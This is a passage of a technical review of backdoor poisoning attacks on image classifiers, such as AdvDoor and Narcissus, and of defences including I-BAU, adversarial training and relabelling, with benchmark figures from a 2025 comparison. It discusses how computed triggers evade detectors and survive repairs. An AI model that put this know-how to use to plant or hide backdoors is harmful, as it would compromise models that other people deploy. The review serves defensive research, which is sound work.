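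Later evidence on the observation conflicts. *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024) reports similarities between adversarial and triggered images in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In *ABDP*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues use untargeted attacks to find a backdoor's target class. But in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues found that the target class was among the least common wrong predictions for perturbed images. With the warping trigger, only 1.03% of these images were assigned to it.

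Differences in either the models or the perturbation settings could explain the conflict between the two teams' results. The warping attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on Mu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but only 60% of the time on the one Abad and colleagues used in this comparison. Abad and colleagues kept the perturbation budget at 8/255, while Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each attack.

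### The repair and its results

If the defender has some clean images, the repair takes three steps:

1. Compute an untargeted perturbation for each clean image.
2. Train the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels.
3. Train it on the unperturbed images to recover lost accuracy.

Mu and colleagues used 5% of the training set as clean data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. If the perturbations resemble the trigger, the model is trained on something like the trigger with all ten labels, so it no longer predicts the target class when the trigger is present.

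A defender without clean images can start with a random sample of the poisoned training set and repeat the procedure. After each round, the defender runs every training image through the original and repaired models and compares their class scores. The prediction for a frog image with a trigger changes from "bird" to "frog", while a clean image should get similar scores from both models. The images whose scores changed least form the next sample. The sample grows over successive rounds from 10% or 20% of the training set to about 70%.

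The tests covered five attacks with 10% of the training images poisoned. BadNets adds a patch, Blend mixes in a second picture, SIG adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images, the dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image, and WaNet warps the image. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after, clean data | ASR after, no clean data | Clean accuracy before / after, clean data |
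|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.09% | 11.30% | 94.67% / 94.20% |
| Blend | 100% | 0.93% | 1.16% | 94.63% / 93.98% |
| SIG | 98.96% | 1.39% | 1.76% | 94.81% / 93.35% |
| Dynamic | 99.24% | 1.12% | 1.12% | 94.65% / 93.01% |
| WaNet | 99.50% | 0.46% | 0.86% | 94.15% / 94.32% |

The dynamic attack's success rate and clean accuracy are the same whether or not the repair used clean data, so the figures may come from a single experiment. On traffic signs, the repair with clean data reduced every attack's success rate to below 2%, but clean accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.8 points. Without clean data, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points.

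The perturbations account for only part of the drop in the attacks' success rates, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean CIFAR-10 images had already cut the rates to between 4% and 13%, though usually with a larger loss of accuracy. Another concern is that a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose perturbation settings to match it.

An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022), shows why a defender without clean data needs to sort the images. It trained the model on perturbed copies of the poisoned data without sorting them first. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate fell quickly but rose again as training continued, presumably because the poisoned images still had their false labels. Stopping training early left the attack with a success rate of 14% to 29% and the model with an accuracy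 of about 70% on clean images.

### Training against one shared perturbation

Progressive Backdoor Erasing computes a separate perturbation for each image, but a fixed trigger is the same on every image. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, built this into their repair, I-BAU. They wrote the repair as a two-level optimisation:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ) ], where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

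Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the xᵢ are n clean images with correct labels yᵢ. The inner step looks for the single perturbation δ that most raises the average loss over all the images. The outer step changes the weights to lower that loss. The defender doesn't need to know the target class.

The obvious method is to alternate between the two, computing a universal perturbation with the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and then training against it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times and found the results erratic. One reason they give is that the algorithm adds up steps computed for individual images, which can cancel one another. Another is that the inner search never finds the exact maximum, so the outer step should take into account how δ would change if the weights changed. I-BAU therefore updates the weights with

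∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

The first term treats the perturbation as fixed. The second corrects for how the perturbation changes with the weights, which the algorithm estimates from the curvature of the loss. At an exact maximum inside the norm limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero, and so would the correction.

In theory, looking for a single perturbation shared by all images also reduces the amount of clean data needed. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues derive a bound on the error for new images, with one term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of clean images. If each image has its own perturbation, that term has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of pixel values. In one CIFAR-10 test with 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 4.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

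In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the defender had 5,000 clean images and the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training set. I-BAU reduced the attack success rate of seven triggers from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On traffic signs, attack success fell to about 5% or less and clean accuracy rose slightly. The CIFAR-10 figures somewhat favour I-BAU, because the researchers reported attack success at the point where I-BAU's accuracy had dropped to about that of the best competing defence.

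A TUAP seems an ideal target for this method because the inner step searches for nearly the same kind of pattern. The tests limited the norm to 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 10/255 has an L2 norm of about 2.2, well within the limit.

The match is worse for a one-to-one attack. With ten equally common classes, a many-to-one trigger causes errors on 90% of the clean images, but a one-to-one trigger has to affect only the 10% in the source class. The inner step maximises the average loss over all images, so it may find a different perturbation and leave the trigger alone. A defender could run the search on one class at a time, but that would remove some of I-BAU's speed advantage. (It took about 7 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 385 for Neural Cleanse.)

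Zeng and colleagues tested eleven attacks, but not AdvDoor. The closest to it may be a faint pattern with a limited L2 norm. I-BAU cut that attack's success rate from 100% to 7.48% on CIFAR-10. The GN-TUAP tests used a TUAP, but I-BAU left those networks too inaccurate to use.

### Counting the steps to a new label

Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), used adversarial perturbations to correct the training data instead. When they attacked clean and triggered images on backdoored networks, the triggered images took more steps of projected gradient descent to change label than the clean ones, and at least 40% of those that changed went back to their true class. Their explanation is that the perturbed image no longer activates the backdoor neurons, so the network responds to the rest of the picture.

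The defence follows from this:

1. Train a network on the whole poisoned dataset.
2. Perturb every training image until its predicted label changes, and record the number of steps and the new label.
3. Take the 20% of images that needed the most steps, after an adjustment for the size of their gradients, and replace their labels with the new ones.
4. Retrain. If clean accuracy is much lower than the original network's, reduce the share by two points and try again.

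At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, this reduced the success of six attacks from at least 98% to below 1%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Across five of the attacks, the sorting step found an average of 98.35% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones. That would leave about 80 of 5,000 poisoned images with false labels. The defence was weaker at 1% poisoning, where the network responds less strongly to the trigger. *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (2024) also reports that poisoned images resist perturbation better than clean ones, and uses this difference to find the poisoned images.

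The relabelling should work well against a TUAP, because reversing the trigger restores the original frog. The sorting may fail, because the triggered frog and a typical bird in the linear example both score +4 after poisoning. Each step of 1/255 can change the score by 0.8, so both images change label after five steps. As with model mutation, only heavier poisoning would make the triggered images stand out. Yin and colleagues did not test a TUAP, but the 2025 comparison that reran AdvDoor includes both their defence and I-BAU.

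### Ordinary adversarial training

A developer can also use adversarial perturbations from the start of training. Ordinary adversarial training computes a fresh perturbation for every image and trains on the result:

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Its purpose is to protect the finished model from adversarial examples, and it may make some backdoors worse. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), added a small patch to 5% of the training images without changing any labels. They then compared ordinary and adversarial training:

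| Dataset | ASR, ordinary / adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% / 67.2% | 99.1% / 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% / 99.9% | 90% / 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% / 65.4% | 72.4% / 55.5% |

Adversarial training discourages the network from using features that a small perturbation can change. Weng and colleagues argue that the network then relies more on robust features, such as a visible patch. The NeurIPS (2020) review of their paper suggested the narrower conclusion that robust models are more likely to learn triggers that are consistent with the image's class. That conclusion doesn't cover AdvDoor, because AdvDoor uses false labels.

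Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect of adversarial training depends on the perturbation budget and the type of trigger. When the trigger was a patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after training with a budget of 12/255. At 16/255 its success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Training against small shifts in pixel positions worked much better, cutting the patch's success to 3.03% with a clean accuracy of 84.21%.

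The results were reversed for Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image. Training against shifted pixels left the attack's success rate at about 80%, but training with a per-pixel budget of 4/255 reduced it from 98.47% to 4.56%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 87.17%. Random noise that lowered clean accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 56.86%, so the perturbations had to be adversarial to work this well.

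The linear example suggests why a TUAP should behave more like Blend than like a patch. A perturbation with budget ε can move any image's score towards the wrong class by ε Σ|wᵢ|, and the same formula, with the trigger's budget as ε, gives the matched trigger's effect. If poisoning has given a 10/255 trigger an effect of 8, the perturbations used in adversarial training at 10/255 can also move every clean image's score by 8, enough to misclassify a frog that scores −4. Training has to shrink the weights to prevent this, which also weakens the trigger.

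Adversarial training doesn't remove a patch backdoor because the patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. Suppose a patch changes 48 values by half the brightness range. For the patch to have an effect of 8, the weights under it must add up to 16. With those weights, a 10/255 perturbation of a clean image has an effect of only about 0.6.

Adversarial training also interferes with the poisoned images. If its perturbation budget is at least as large as the trigger's, the perturbation can subtract the trigger from a poisoned frog image. The network then trains on a trigger-free frog image labelled "bird", which contradicts thousands of correctly labelled frog images.

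Gao and colleagues did not test a trigger computed as a TUAP. They tried an attack designed to survive adversarial training, which used gradient matching much as Silent Killer does. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against training at 8/255, but even without a defence it succeeded at most 48.68% of the time, so a stronger attack might do better. They also combined the two kinds of perturbation, which kept the success rate of every attack they tried on CIFAR-10 below 6% but lowered average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%.

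*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still summarises the research as showing that robustness to some adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. That summary fits a patch trigger at moderate budgets, but it is probably wrong for a faint trigger within the training budget.

### Testing a repaired model

Most of these studies test a repair by checking whether the original trigger still works. Abad and colleagues argue that this test is too narrow, because many patterns can produce the internal response that poisoning created. They repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and then searched for alternative triggers, computed separately for each image, that led the network to predict the target class through a similar internal response.

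| Repair | Original trigger's success | Alternative triggers' success |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 8–10% | 63–85% |

BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. The researchers also retrained models on correctly labelled images containing the alternative triggers, a method that resembles Progressive Backdoor Erasing. A new search on the retrained ResNet-18 models still found triggers that worked on more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four attacks.

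It is less certain that these alternative triggers exploit what remains of the backdoor. Abad and colleagues do not report running the same search on clean models. They tested only the original triggers there, and those did no better than chance. But targeted perturbations, such as Nakkiran's, also work on networks without a backdoor. The similar internal response is some evidence that a backdoor remains, but genuine images of the target class may also produce part of that response.

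A fair test would therefore run the same search, with the same budget, on the repaired model and on a clean model of the same design. It should also apply the repair to a clean model, since adversarial retraining can make any network harder to attack. If the target class is easier to reach in the repaired backdoored model than in the repaired clean one, some of the backdoor has probably survived.

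AdvDoor's original trigger needs the same comparison with a clean model, because a TUAP can work on a clean model too. Reducing the trigger's success rate to near zero could require making the model more robust than one trained on clean data.

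## An independent test of AdvDoor, 2025

The GN-TUAP paper reran AdvDoor's trigger only as a competitor to its own. *SoK*, by Abad and colleagues, appeared in November 2025. It studied how researchers evaluate backdoor defences and proposed no new attack. AdvDoor was one of five attacks it used to compare defences under the same conditions.

### The design

The other four attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Narcissus. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that uses a surrogate model to compute a trigger resembling the target class. The researchers trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full 1,000-class ImageNet-1K. A vision transformer divides an image into squares and processes them together.

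The researchers poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training set, and also ran the defences with no poisoning. They tested Narcissus in fewer settings because it can alter only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100. The number of defences is 15 in the paper's text but 16 in its table, including three that detect poisoned models. The study included more than 3,000 experiments and took over 170 days of computing time.

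Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its official code. They considered this the only fair option, but acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. A user who doesn't know the attack would struggle to choose better settings, so they may get similar results.

The higher poisoning rates are extreme for CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. A rate of 0.5% adds 250 falsely labelled images to the target class, and a rate of 20% adds 10,000, or twenty for every genuine one, which anyone who counted the labels would notice. AdvDoor also can't have been one-to-one throughout, because a rate of 5% requires 2,500 images and a single source class has only 500.

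### AdvDoor's success by dataset

Without any defence, AdvDoor's average success rates were:

| Victim | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 4.65% | 99.96% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.85% | 99.22% | 0.02% |
| VGG-19 | 2.74% | 99.73% | 0.07% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.84% | 95.76% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate was close to the 98% reported in AdvDoor's abstract, and it was the highest of the five attacks on all three convolutional networks. The attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 1 point, while BadNets lowered it by more than 8 points on both the DenseNet and the ResNet.

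The averages also imply that AdvDoor needed little poisoned data. If they weight the four poisoning rates equally, an average of 99.22% on the ResNet means the attack succeeded at least about 97% of the time at every rate, including 0.5%. The same calculation gives at least 83% for the vision transformer.

On ImageNet, the trigger seems to have had no effect. The DenseNet misclassified about 30% of clean images, an average of 0.03% for each of the 999 wrong classes, so ordinary mistakes could account for the 0.02% success rate. On MNIST, the trigger had some effect, since ordinary mistakes would put only about 0.1% of images in any one wrong class, but it was useless as an attack.

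### Why it might have failed

Abad and colleagues note that AdvDoor was ineffective on MNIST and leave out some results for that reason, but they don't explain the failures. The following explanations are conjecture.

A small perturbation budget probably doesn't explain the MNIST result. Silent Killer used a budget four times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, but it kept the correct labels. With false labels, Liao and colleagues planted a backdoor on MNIST using ten images and a grid that changed pixels by a single brightness step. The 2025 study poisoned about 300 MNIST images even at its lowest rate, so a weak trigger should have been learnable. Clipping would have weakened the trigger further, because a perturbation can't darken a black background, but the changes that brighten it would have remained.

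Poor transfer from the surrogate doesn't explain the failures either. It would only remove the attacker's head start, and Phan and colleagues planted a backdoor in traffic-sign networks with a random pattern, which gives no head start. The number of classes can't explain both failures, because MNIST has fewer classes than CIFAR-100 and ImageNet has more.

Random cropping and resizing might explain the failure on ImageNet. Developers usually do both during training, which would shift and stretch a fine pattern differently each time. Blend's trigger also covers the whole image and still succeeded 85% to 91% of the time, but a blended picture has large shapes that stay recognisable after cropping. Such cropping is less common with MNIST, so it wouldn't explain the failure there.

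The pattern across attacks suggests a problem in the implementation. Narcissus, the only other attack that computes its trigger on a surrogate model, failed on the same two datasets as AdvDoor. The three attacks with ready-made triggers worked on all three datasets, though WaNet was less reliable. A fault in computing, scaling or storing the triggers could therefore have affected both AdvDoor and Narcissus. However, Narcissus was also limited on ImageNet because even poisoning every image in its target class would alter only about 0.1% of the training set, so the shared failure is weaker evidence of such a fault.

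The paper doesn't give AdvDoor's perturbation budget, and the researchers planned to share their code only after the paper was accepted. Three of them later worked on *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which measured how noticeable ten attacks are but didn't include AdvDoor. The two attacks in that study closest to AdvDoor are Narcissus and Grond, which compute their triggers on a surrogate model but keep the correct labels.

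The results for Narcissus and Grond give some support to the idea that larger images need a larger budget. On Tiny ImageNet, Narcissus succeeded 99% of the time, but its test-time trigger changed pixels by up to 0.59 of the brightness range, compared with 0.19 on CIFAR-10. Grond kept roughly its CIFAR-10 budget on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten ImageNet classes. With 5% of the images poisoned, its success rate was 60.2%, compared with 92.9% on CIFAR-10, and with 0.3% poisoned it was 1.8%. AdvDoor uses false labels, which should make it less sensitive to the budget, so these figures are only a partial guide to how it would perform.

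### Detection, compared with 2021

Abad and colleagues also poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. Unicorn is a form of trigger inversion that can search for altered features or transformed images as well as patches. BAN adds adversarial noise to a network's neurons, which tends to activate a backdoor if there is one.

The results varied with the set-up, but the detectors caught successful AdvDoor and BadNets attacks on different architectures and missed successful Narcissus attacks. Detection worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. AdvDoor barely planted a backdoor on MNIST, so failing to flag a model there is little evidence of a weak detector.

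This seems to contradict the 2021 abstract, which reports that detectors caught only about 37% of AdvDoor models. But several things differed or may have differed:

- Unicorn dates from 2023 and BAN from 2024, so Zhang and colleagues can't have used either. They may have used Neural Cleanse.
- The 2025 result concerns CIFAR-100, while the 2021 abstract names no dataset. With 100 classes, a detector has 99 others against which to judge the target class, so an outlier is easier to recognise.
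- The attack in 2021 may have been one-to-one, which would make the standard version of Neural Cleanse a poor test.
- The perturbation budgets may have differed, and so may the poisoning rates.
- The 2021 figure is a single rate for all the poisoned models, whereas the 2025 finding covers only attacks that worked.

Both results could be right. AdvDoor might evade detectors only in some set-ups, just as its trigger evaded activation clustering in only some of the class-by-class tests. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate, and Abad and colleagues don't mention testing any clean models.

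Detection may also have succeeded because AdvDoor's trigger rarely worked without poisoning. On CIFAR-100, the triggers' average success was below 1% under every defence when the training data were clean. If AdvDoor's trigger counted for a fifth of that average, its no-poison baseline was at most about 4%, much lower than Silent Killer's 46% to 74% on CIFAR-10. Poisoning would then have made the target class far easier to reach, which is the case that a search for shortcuts can detect in the earlier linear example. The paper doesn't specify which triggers went into the average, so this baseline is uncertain.

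The failure to catch Narcissus is also hard to interpret. Narcissus had an average success rate of between 47% and 84% on CIFAR-100, and a weaker backdoor leaves less for a detector to find. AdvDoor differed from Narcissus in both labelling and success rate, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the false labels.

### Where a computed trigger leaves traces

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* helps to test a claim behind AdvDoor, that poisoned images blend in with genuine ones when the trigger pushes images towards the target class. Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of attacks in the image, in the network's activations and in its weights. Every type of attack they studied left more than a slight trace in at least one of the three.

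In the activations, a silhouette score measured how well poisoned training images separated from clean ones. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack and poisoning rate | Success rate | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 0.3% | 100% | 0.355 |
| Narcissus, 0.3% | 98.9% | −0.007 |
| BadNets, 5% | 100% | 0.507 |
| Narcissus, 5% | 100% | 0.491 |

With 150 poisoned images, Narcissus succeeded almost every time and its poisoned images didn't form a separate group. With 2,500, they separated about as clearly as images with a patch. AdvDoor's trigger also needs few poisoned images, so if it behaves similarly, an attacker could make it work without those images forming a separate group.

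But Narcissus poisons only genuine images of the target class, which would already resemble the rest of that class, whereas AdvDoor has to make a frog resemble a bird. A second measure, which compares clean test images with triggered ones, is closer to AdvDoor's situation because most triggered test images come from other classes. At 0.3% poisoning, this distance was 1.90 for Narcissus and 2.54 for BadNets, a much smaller difference than on the first measure, and at 5% Narcissus did slightly worse. A computed trigger therefore seems to have a real but modest advantage at low poisoning rates.

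Whether AdvDoor's trigger is invisible, as the paper claims, also depends on how invisibility is measured. Grond's trigger changes each CIFAR-10 pixel by at most about 9 steps out of 255, while the BadNets patch changes some by more than 200. But Grond's total change over the whole image is almost seven times as large as the patch's. Grond left little trace in the model's weights, but its attacker edits the weights during training, which an AdvDoor attacker can't do.

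Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, propose a detector for triggers that overlap with an image's ordinary features. They found that on face recognition, Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger. Their method perturbs clean images to move them out of their own class, without choosing a destination, and flags a class where unusually many end up. This resembles Mu and colleagues' observation that untargeted perturbations lead to the backdoor's target class. Later evidence on that observation conflicts.

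The method then tries to recover the trigger itself by comparing the suspect network with one trained on a few clean images and filtering out the features to which both respond. This could filter out a TUAP trigger, because a clean network may respond to it too. Sun and colleagues report success on digits, traffic signs and faces against six attacks, including BadNets and a sine-wave pattern, but none of the six uses an adversarial perturbation.

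### Removing the backdoor

The other thirteen defences in *SoK* aim to prevent, filter out or remove a backdoor. The table gives averages for CIFAR-100 over all attacks and architectures. For comparison, the undefended networks averaged about 80% clean accuracy without poisoning.

| Defence | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, none poisoned | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
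| BadExpert | 66.8% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 69.1% | 46.5% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 68.3% | 62.1% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% | 71.6% | 60.5% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 17.5% | 55.3% | 48.4% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 26.2% | 39.6% | 38.2% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Yin and colleagues' relabelling | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

BadExpert is meant to detect triggered inputs, and Metasift is meant to find a clean subset of the training data. With PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network, which the defender then replaces.

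These averages imply minimum success rates for AdvDoor. At 20% poisoning, they cover only four attacks, without Narcissus. If the four count equally, BadExpert's average of 98.7% means that AdvDoor still succeeded at least 95% of the time, and the average for spectral signatures implies at least 81%. That method removes a limited share of each class, so it was unlikely to work at this poisoning rate.

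NAD and PDB offered the best balance between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy. Abad and colleagues write that both cut the success of "localized/additive triggers" on CIFAR-100 to 1% or less. AdvDoor also adds its trigger to the image, but it probably survived both defences at least in part, unless missing runs distorted the averages. At 0.5% poisoning, the five attacks averaged 32% success against NAD, or 160 points in total. Narcissus can account for at most 100 of those points. WaNet averaged 43% over all poisoning rates even without a defence, and it probably did no better at this one, the lowest. If BadNets and Blend contribute a point each, at least 15 points are left for AdvDoor. The same calculation for PDB leaves about 26.

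I-BAU and the relabelling method of Yin and colleagues should work well against a TUAP, and in their original main tests on CIFAR-10 they reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. With default settings on CIFAR-100, I-BAU halved the accuracy of networks that had no backdoor, and the relabelling method reduced it to less than 4%. The relabelling method also brought average attack success at 0.5% poisoning down to zero, so AdvDoor's success must have been zero too, but the resulting networks were useless. These runs don't show whether either defence would work against AdvDoor with better settings.

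The results also vary by chance between runs. When the researchers repeated a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 ten times, clean accuracy was stable under most defences, but the attack's success rate fluctuated widely under more than half of the defences. They report no repeated runs for AdvDoor.
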